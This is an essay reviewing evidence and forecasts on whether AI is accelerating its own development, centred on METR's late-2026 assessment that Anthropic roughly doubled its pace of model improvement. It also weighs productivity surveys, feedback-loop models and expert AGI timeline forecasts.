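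Fields that depend on slow or expensive observations should be the last to speed up. Particle physicists may need decades to plan and build a new collider. To learn whether a drug makes people live longer, medical researchers must either follow participants for many years or find an early sign that reliably predicts lifespan. AI might well find such a sign, but researchers would still have to follow some people for years to confirm that it works.

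## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI companies hold most of the evidence on whether bottlenecks are slowing automated research, and they publish little of it. The best evidence available to outsiders so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the company's use of AI was probably the main reason.

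### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for the computing power used in training, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on running AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list and notes that Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR accepts no payment for such work, but AI companies let it use their models for free.

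The estimate of a doubling applies to what METR calls "well-specified" tasks, those a computer or a language model can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main evidence it could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's models have gained points on the index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had in the previous two.

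METR had expected a smaller acceleration. Research gets harder as it advances, and past progress depended on adding computing power, so a marked acceleration would normally require some other input to grow very fast. METR is confident that Anthropic did not start adding training compute faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have reached only 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI makes progress about 67 per cent faster. With the same share, that figure would be about 23 per cent at the low end of METR's range for the pace and 114 per cent at the high end.

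METR reached that guess largely by elimination. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. The timing also fits, since Claude became able to write code unaided for hours at about the time the trend steepened. But several things changed at Anthropic in late 2025, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part then. METR may also have missed an explanation, and the public can't examine most of the evidence against the ones it considered.

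METR also looked for bottlenecks in ideas, data, training compute and experimental compute. It found no evidence of any that would prevent further progress within 12 months, but its view of them changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in the result. The company it studied keeps buying chips, so the finding doesn't settle the disagreement over Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, which concern what extra researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of experiments.

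### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and said the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team did not fully agree about it.

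Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

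McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. By early December it did not seem to have done so, though it had partly answered the question in its documents for investors.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous abilities, includes a threshold that is reached when AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August the company reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. METR later calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, according to Rodriguez. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The 1.97 estimate is uncertain by about 0.5 or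 more in either direction, which is too much to distinguish it from 2.

Anthropic then changed its position within eight days. In its filing of 2 November, it warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ*, Anthropic also admitted in that filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. In the 10 November version, Anthropic treated the threshold as reached. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* points out that the policy also counts acceleration the company merely expects. The filing is therefore partly a forecast about Anthropic's next models and only weakly confirms METR's measurement.

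### How firm is the factor of two?

The philosopher Toby Ord interpreted the benchmark scores differently. Claude Mythos was trained in a much larger run than its predecessors, and a larger run tends to produce a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for such a jump, he found that progress since October 2025 had been only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 15 points a year and gained 28 in the past year. If 7 of those points came from a jump caused by an unusually large increase in computing power, the underlying pace was 21 points a year, 1.4 times the old one. Anyone who fitted a single line through all the scores would attribute the whole gain to a faster pace. The two interpretations lead to different forecasts for the next year, because the jump won't recur unless the company makes another unusually large increase in computing power.

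Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had not let it publish, rather than on the benchmark scores. METR does say that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair answer to Ord, but outsiders cannot judge which of them is right without seeing that evidence.

Other choices also change the estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the range METR obtained by varying its methods, and a lower estimate based on all developers' models. Anthropic had published an earlier figure in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document of test results released with that model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than this earlier one because METR included newer, unreleased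 models.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's AECI scores | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, the same scores with other methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Ord, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | 2 (1.3 to 3) |

Every figure in the table is above 1, so Anthropic's scores have probably been rising faster. How much faster is much less certain, and the estimates are not independent, since they reuse many of the same scores.

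Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned that the acceleration may be confined to tasks with clear grading, and that work with vaguer goals may not have sped up as much. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the same split in the studies of whole research projects, doing very well with quick scores and badly without them. Training on gradable tasks could raise the AECI quickly while adding little to the judgement needed for open questions.

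The AECI could also understate growth in what models can do in the world, and METR found signs that it sometimes has. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where benchmark scores have not accelerated much even though models have begun to settle famous problems. Most mathematics tests have a maximum score, so a model that could prove the Riemann Hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance would get no extra marks for it.

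### One company's trend and the public one

Epoch AI's public index shows no sign that the pace of progress has recently doubled. Its best score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. Between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and that of GPT-6 Astra 13 months later, it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. That is barely faster, although METR thinks Anthropic doubled its pace over nearly the same period.

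Unreleased models may explain part of the difference, because METR's analysis includes three that are not in Epoch's index. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, and METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace.

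If every company released every model three months after finishing it, the public trend would be three months late but just as steep, so an acceleration would still be visible. A delay between training and release can hide an acceleration when it is so recent that most of the faster models are unreleased, or when the gap between internal and public models is growing. If internal models gained 28 points a year and public ones 15, the gap would widen by more than a point a month.

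However, the newest internal models raised the estimate only from 1.7 to 1.9, so they probably account for little of the difference. A more important reason is that Epoch takes its best score from whichever company is ahead. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year while the public frontier gained 14, and they now gain 19. Anthropic's pace would be 1.9 times its earlier pace but only 1.4 times the public frontier's. Part of its acceleration would then be catching up with OpenAI and Google.

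METR considers this possible. It also suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its earlier models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors did. If so, the benchmark scores understated those models' abilities. Tadepalli, whose model of capability and efficiency left it very uncertain whether acceleration would sustain itself, tried to check METR's result with public data. Rodriguez reports that he expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced by it.

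Growth in time horizons also sped up, but earlier. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) puts the newer doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth a year. It reports that in March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks.

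This faster trend began around 2024, when models could do little to help build their successors. Epoch's index also rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, links the change to rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning and predicts that the pace will fall back once that spending is a large part of the total. So AI progress has accelerated before for reasons unrelated to recursive self-improvement, and METR's baseline already includes most of that earlier gain.

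We can't tell from time horizons whether the pace has doubled again since October 2025. METR could only say that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because it has too few long tasks to measure longer horizons reliably. Two weeks after the Anthropic report, METR's evaluation of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

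### Assistance and autonomy

Anthropic has an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, meaning that Claude does the work from beginning to end under human supervision. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Michael Sellitto, who heads Anthropic's policy work in the Asia-Pacific region, put the share at about zero at the start of 2026, 3 per cent in March and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to decide which work qualified, so the figures depend on how well Claude can assess its own work.

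A share of the work is not a speed-up. Under Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26}\approx1.35$$

times as fast. In March, with 3 per cent, it would have been 1.03 times as fast. The scores began to rise faster in October 2025, when Claude led almost none of the work. If AI caused most of the acceleration, it must have done so mainly by helping people with work that they still led.

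Anthropic's staff gave METR a similar account, describing AI as an assistant that sped up their research, with only early signs of work that it could do alone. McCandlish summarizes METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. One researcher told METR that colleagues had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". AI helps here by letting researchers test ideas with less effort, but people still supply the ideas and decide which results matter.

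Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same distinction in an essay on 30 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes him as saying that AI cannot yet build its own successor, but "may be capable of it in the near future". He proposed that companies should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days. Such a rule would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. A 14-day wait would make little difference while each generation takes months, but it would matter a lot if generations shrank to weeks. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the wait, and that the company decides which work is exempt as safety research.

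How much further AI can speed up its own development depends partly on how much of the work it can do without people. Under Amdahl's law, the largest gains come when little of the work still has to wait for people. A rise from 3 to 26 per cent in five months therefore matters more as a trend than as a cause of faster progress now, unless the remaining three-quarters consists of the tasks that agents do worst.

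### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's employees think AI helps them by far more than METR's factor of two. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model in October said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had given a figure half as large. METR regards these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain doesn't produce an equal gain for the company.

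A trial that METR ran in early 2025 gives it reason to be wary of such answers. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed that it had reduced their time by 20 per cent. The tools they used are long out of date, so the slowdown is not evidence about current models, but people's ability to judge their own speed has presumably not improved as fast as the tools have.

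With AI, the programmers took 1.19 times as long as they would have without it, but they believed they had taken 0.8 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting the Anthropic figure for an error of the same proportion would reduce it from 12 to 8. Overconfidence on the scale measured in 2025 therefore does not fully explain the gap between the polls and METR's estimate.

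Most of the difference may come from what people have in mind when they answer. If AI makes someone 12 times as fast at 55 per cent of a job and leaves the rest unchanged, Amdahl's law gives

$$\frac{1}{0.45+\dfrac{0.55}{12}}\approx2.0$$

so a twelvefold gain on the tasks that come to mind is compatible with a doubling overall. People also use AI for work that they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who makes 12 charts in the time it used to take to make one has not become 12 times as useful if only two of the charts mattered.

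Counts of output have the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average between 2021 and 2025. Developers outside AI companies have also used AI to write far more code, but they have released only modestly more software. Nobody knows how much of Anthropic's extra code makes its models better.

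*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes an experiment that METR began in August 2025 to improve on the earlier 2025 trial, with more developers and newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time to finish tasks with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considers these data unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger.

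The problem was that developers chose which tasks to submit, knowing they might be randomly assigned to work without AI. One told METR (2026) that he avoided submitting tasks that would take AI 2 hours and him 20, because doing them without AI would be too painful. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taxis.

A made-up example shows how badly this can distort the result. A developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each with or without AI, and two take 20 hours each without it and 2 hours each with it. All ten take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI makes the developer 2.8 times as fast. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the remaining eight take 16 hours either way, and the trial shows no benefit. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it, which makes the best method for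 measuring its effect less reliable.

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI, but they again rely on people to judge their own speed, which is difficult. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) therefore asked separately how much faster AI made people and how much more value they produced with it. METR considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence, but a flawed one, because respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

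In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had drawn reassurance from a staff survey that was too small and poorly framed to provide much evidence either way. Earlier answers also varied a lot. A LessWrong post by wunan quotes an account of an Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of more than 3. A gap that large means a few very enthusiastic people are pulling up the mean, and the same may be true of the average of 12.

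The polls may still be useful for tracking change over time. If similar people answer the same question with the same biases, a doubling within a few months suggests that the newer model helps them noticeably more. But it doesn't show that research at Anthropic became twice as fast again over the summer, and the benchmark scores don't suggest that it did.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

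A doubling of the pace does not show that progress would keep speeding up by itself. Anthropic was also hiring and adding chips throughout the year, and a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without either.

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues proposed a test for whether acceleration would sustain itself. They calculated that it would if each additional point on the ECI raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They estimated the actual gain at about 9 per cent and rising.

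The threshold implies that each point takes roughly 15 per cent more research than the one before, since productivity has to rise by that much just to keep up. If AI raises productivity by a fraction $x$ per point, and staff and chips together grow by a factor $I$ while models gain $n$ points, then

$$\frac{\text{new pace}}{\text{old pace}}=I\left(\frac{1+x}{1.15}\right)^{n}$$

If staff and chips stop growing, $I$ is 1. The table shows the pace after another 15 points, which is about a year of progress at the public rate.

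| Gain in productivity per point | Pace after 15 more points, with no new staff or chips |
|---|---|
| none | 0.12 times |
| 9 per cent | 0.45 times |
| 15 per cent | unchanged |
| 20 per cent | 1.9 times |

At 9 per cent, progress would slow by more than half but would still be nearly four times as fast as without AI's help. So the feedback can be strong and useful yet fall well short of sustaining itself. Small differences in the gain per point have large effects because they compound with every point.

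METR's report came out about two months later and doesn't state a gain per point, but the same formula allows a rough conversion. Suppose that staff and chips had been growing just fast enough to hold the pace at 15 points a year, so that $I$ was $1.15^{15}$, or about 8, and that they went on growing at that rate. If the pace then rose steadily until it had doubled after a year, models would have gained about 22.5 points in that year, and

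$$2=1.15^{15}\left(\frac{1+x}{1.15}\right)^{22.5},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x\approx0.08$$

This is close to Cunningham and colleagues' 9 per cent. With METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the acceleration, $x$ would be about 3 per cent, and with its upper figure of 3, about 11 per cent. All of these are below the threshold. The conversion ignores any help that AI gave before October 2025, which lowers the result, and credits AI with the whole acceleration instead of 80 per cent, which raises it. It also treats Anthropic's points as equal to Epoch's. But it suggests that METR's findings support the September estimate.

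The technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he argued that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an explosion. He based this partly on OpenAI's models not having improved on real research tasks taken from the company's own work.

METR's findings weaken that part of the case, at least for Anthropic, where research on well-specified tasks has sped up, most likely because of AI. They don't show that the loop is strong enough, and Naam could reasonably point out that OpenAI's research tasks are closer to the messy work that METR couldn't measure. But Naam estimates a much larger shortfall than Cunningham and colleagues do. Going from 9 per cent to 15 requires a loop about 1.7 times as strong, whereas a loop 5 times as strong would raise productivity by 45 per cent per point.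 The two estimates may not measure the same thing, but if they do, the conversion from METR's figures fits the smaller shortfall better.

METR also found signs that some growth rates had recently increased again, and it sees a significant risk that further progress will bring faster acceleration. This could happen long before the loop passes Cunningham and colleagues' test. If each point brings a gain of 9 per cent, and staff and chips together keep growing eightfold a year, the pace rises further under the formula. Companies are still buying chips as fast as they can get them, so for now the speed of AI progress depends on both the loop and those purchases.

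## What do researchers and forecasters expect?

Forecasts made in 2026 of when AI will match people range from 2027 to about 2050. Some of the spread comes from disagreement about AI, but forecasters also answered different questions, and some answered before November, when the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and METR's report on Anthropic came out.

### When will machines match people?

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel has 339 experts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that used a demanding definition of AGI. A system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the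 useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. News reports often drop the "if", but it makes a difference. On the experts' figures, the overall chance by 2050 is only

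$$0.8\times0.5=40\text{ per cent}$$

and it doesn't reach 50 per cent until the late 2050s. This is a rough calculation, because it combines medians from two separate answers.

The definition also leads to later forecasts, since a system that fails at even one occupation doesn't count. On average, the same experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of having an impact by 2040 comparable to that of farming or the rise of humans, but their answers about AGI imply only about a 20 per cent chance of reaching it by 2039. Many of them evidently think AI could transform the world before it meets the definition.

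AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to perform every occupation, and the median was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, and most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording of the questions. In answers collected in December 2024, the median for human-level AI was 2042.

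Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has two well-known questions about AGI. The easier one requires a single system to pass for human in a text conversation, do well in a school mathematics exam and play a 1980s video game. The harder one also requires it to assemble a model car, so it depends partly on progress in robotics. In July 2026 the forecasts were August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one.

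The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, defines its milestones by what a company would choose to do. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an automated coder exists once an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median forecast for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, exists once a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The group now expects that milestone in 2027.

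| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Human-level AI | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI in every non-physical occupation, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| Its superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Harder tests, including a robotic one | 2032 |
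| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

### How fast would progress be afterwards?

Someone who expects AGI in 2050 might expect superintelligence in 2051 or in 2100, but few surveys ask about this gap. AI Impacts asked about it in 2022. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of reaching human level, a forecast that allows for a very slow takeoff. AI Impacts also described an argument that AI research by AI could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

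To explore people's reasons in more depth, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The group included seven researchers at frontier AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth.

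Interviewees disagreed mainly over whether steady improvements would lead to automated AI research. Most researchers at frontier companies thought they would, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would need new ideas. Eleven interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty was in telling good ideas from bad, not in producing them.

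The interviews provide little evidence about how fast a takeoff would be. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion for their interviewees as exponential growth in AI's abilities that eventually no longer needs people. Growth is exponential whether abilities double every month or every five years, so two people could accept the definition and expect takeoffs of very different speeds.

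The AI Futures Project does forecast what happens after AI research is automated. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. So they think AI with this ability could follow the superhuman researcher within months. They also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software alone can accelerate AI research, which is a main point of dispute.

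Forecasts about occupations or economic output are only indirect evidence about invention, and hardly anyone asks forecasters about invention directly. One exception is LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which asked the Forecasting Research Institute's panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems. The question is fairly easy to settle, since nobody has to decide how much of Alpöge's proof was Claude's own work.

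### What changed in November?

METR's report moved some forecasts by years. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had moved their forecasts only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They admitted that their original method, which extrapolated METR's time horizons, had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows how long a horizon full automation of coding requires. Three months later, Lifland moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

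Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched this speed-up, and half of these had a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. The date was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

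These dates depend heavily on an uncertain measurement of how much Anthropic's pace rose. If it rose only 1.4-fold, as Ord estimated, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at about 1.3 times. That is the top of the range Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, which thezvi gives as 1.15 to 1.3. If Ord is right, little happened that would justify moving the dates by several years.

thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He also thinks many people overreacted to the report after failing to react to earlier evidence. In the spring, the writer Benjamin Todd had thought it too early to tell whether AI progress was accelerating. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expected an intelligence explosion in three to four years if existing trends continued, or one to two if they sped up.

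Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent after a series of scientific results that included the Riemann proof.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Just before Alpöge's announcement, Metaculus forecast a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 2035, according to thezvi. Five weeks earlier, Terence Tao had said that a proof needed something beyond current AI and might come in 2050. Häggström (2026) writes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the proof was a huge surprise even after AI's earlier successes that year. But Matt Schwartz won $200 on an even-odds bet, made in December 2024, that somebody would prove it by the end of 2026.

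Another Millennium Prize problem, P versus NP, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Within days, the chance of an answer before 2028 rose on a betting market from 5 per cent to more than 50. thezvi considers the rise an overreaction, although he thinks 5 per cent was too low.

Experts have also underestimated benchmark scores. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had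 solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than the scores suggest.

The spring survey gives a clearer case. Its organisers asked experts how long a task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, on METR's measure. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was the older trend. A faster trend had already replaced it.

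### Forecasts that ran ahead

Predictions of machines that can do everything have a much worse record. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

The best-known recent forecast of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. It is a detailed scenario in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence during 2027, mainly by automating its own research. The group has said that the scenario was faster than its members' median forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

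When the project checked the story against events, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and that AI's contribution to research was only about 17 per cent of what the story implied. But in November the group calculated from METR's report that this contribution was five months ahead of the story. AI may have improved that quickly, or one of the two estimates may be badly wrong.

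Ramez Naam thinks the story is still far too fast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares it with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's trend predicted.

Greenblatt's record helps to explain how a forecast can be too low for some tasks and too high for others. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he judged that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably need a large breakthrough. Redwood Research's later *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that he had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it was about 20 times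 as long. On tasks chosen at random from the work of AI companies, it was only a third to a half as long as on METR's. Anyone who extrapolates from one kind of task to the other is therefore likely to be wrong by a large factor.

In 2025 Anthropic predicted that AI matching Nobel laureates in most fields would emerge by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave this about a 6 per cent chance, using his own, more precise definition. Claude's part in the Riemann proof makes the prediction look less far-fetched in mathematics, but Amodei himself says AI cannot yet build its own successor.

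### How much weight can opinion bear?

People at AI companies see unreleased models and private data, so their opinions contain information that others lack. But some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed said that firm believers in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptics added that companies have an incentive to exaggerate to investors. Academics face pressures too. One said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risked being thought "a bit of a crackpot".

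The results also depend on who agrees to answer. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 accepted. Ten of the 25 came through personal recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme, which also funded the study. Their answers show what reasons people give, but not how common each reason is among AI researchers in general.

The forecasters most worried about a fast takeoff form a small circle. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland all commented on Greenblatt's post about Anthropic's prediction before he published it. These ties do not make them wrong, and they often disagree. But when several of them change their forecasts after reading the same METR report, we should count that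 as one piece of evidence.

Superforecasters are more independent of the AI industry, but they earned their reputations mostly on political questions that could be settled fairly soon. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about AI 25 years ahead. Panellists also spent a median of only 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which all covered several questions.

Survey organisers can also influence the answers. In one early question, the Forecasting Research Institute described three possible scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of its panel would eventually choose each as the closest match. Someone who answered "a quarter" for the fastest scenario might have expected a quarter of the panel to choose it, or might have seen a one-in-four chance that the whole panel would. After critics pointed out this ambiguity, the institute changed how it described the result (see the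 discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*). *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) adds that even the slowest scenario was close to AGI, so nobody could choose a future with really slow progress.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them have moved their dates earlier in recent years, but that none seems especially reliable. If forecasters fully used the evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that they have reacted too slowly, which is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of the later dates. The pattern is weaker evidence for a superhuman AI researcher by 2027, because forecasters have most clearly underestimated AI's progress on tests, and such a researcher would also have to do open-ended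 work that tests leave out.

Forecasts that come due within a year or two can help show which forecasters to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panellists who did best on questions like the one about LiveCodeBench Pro and see what they believe about other topics.
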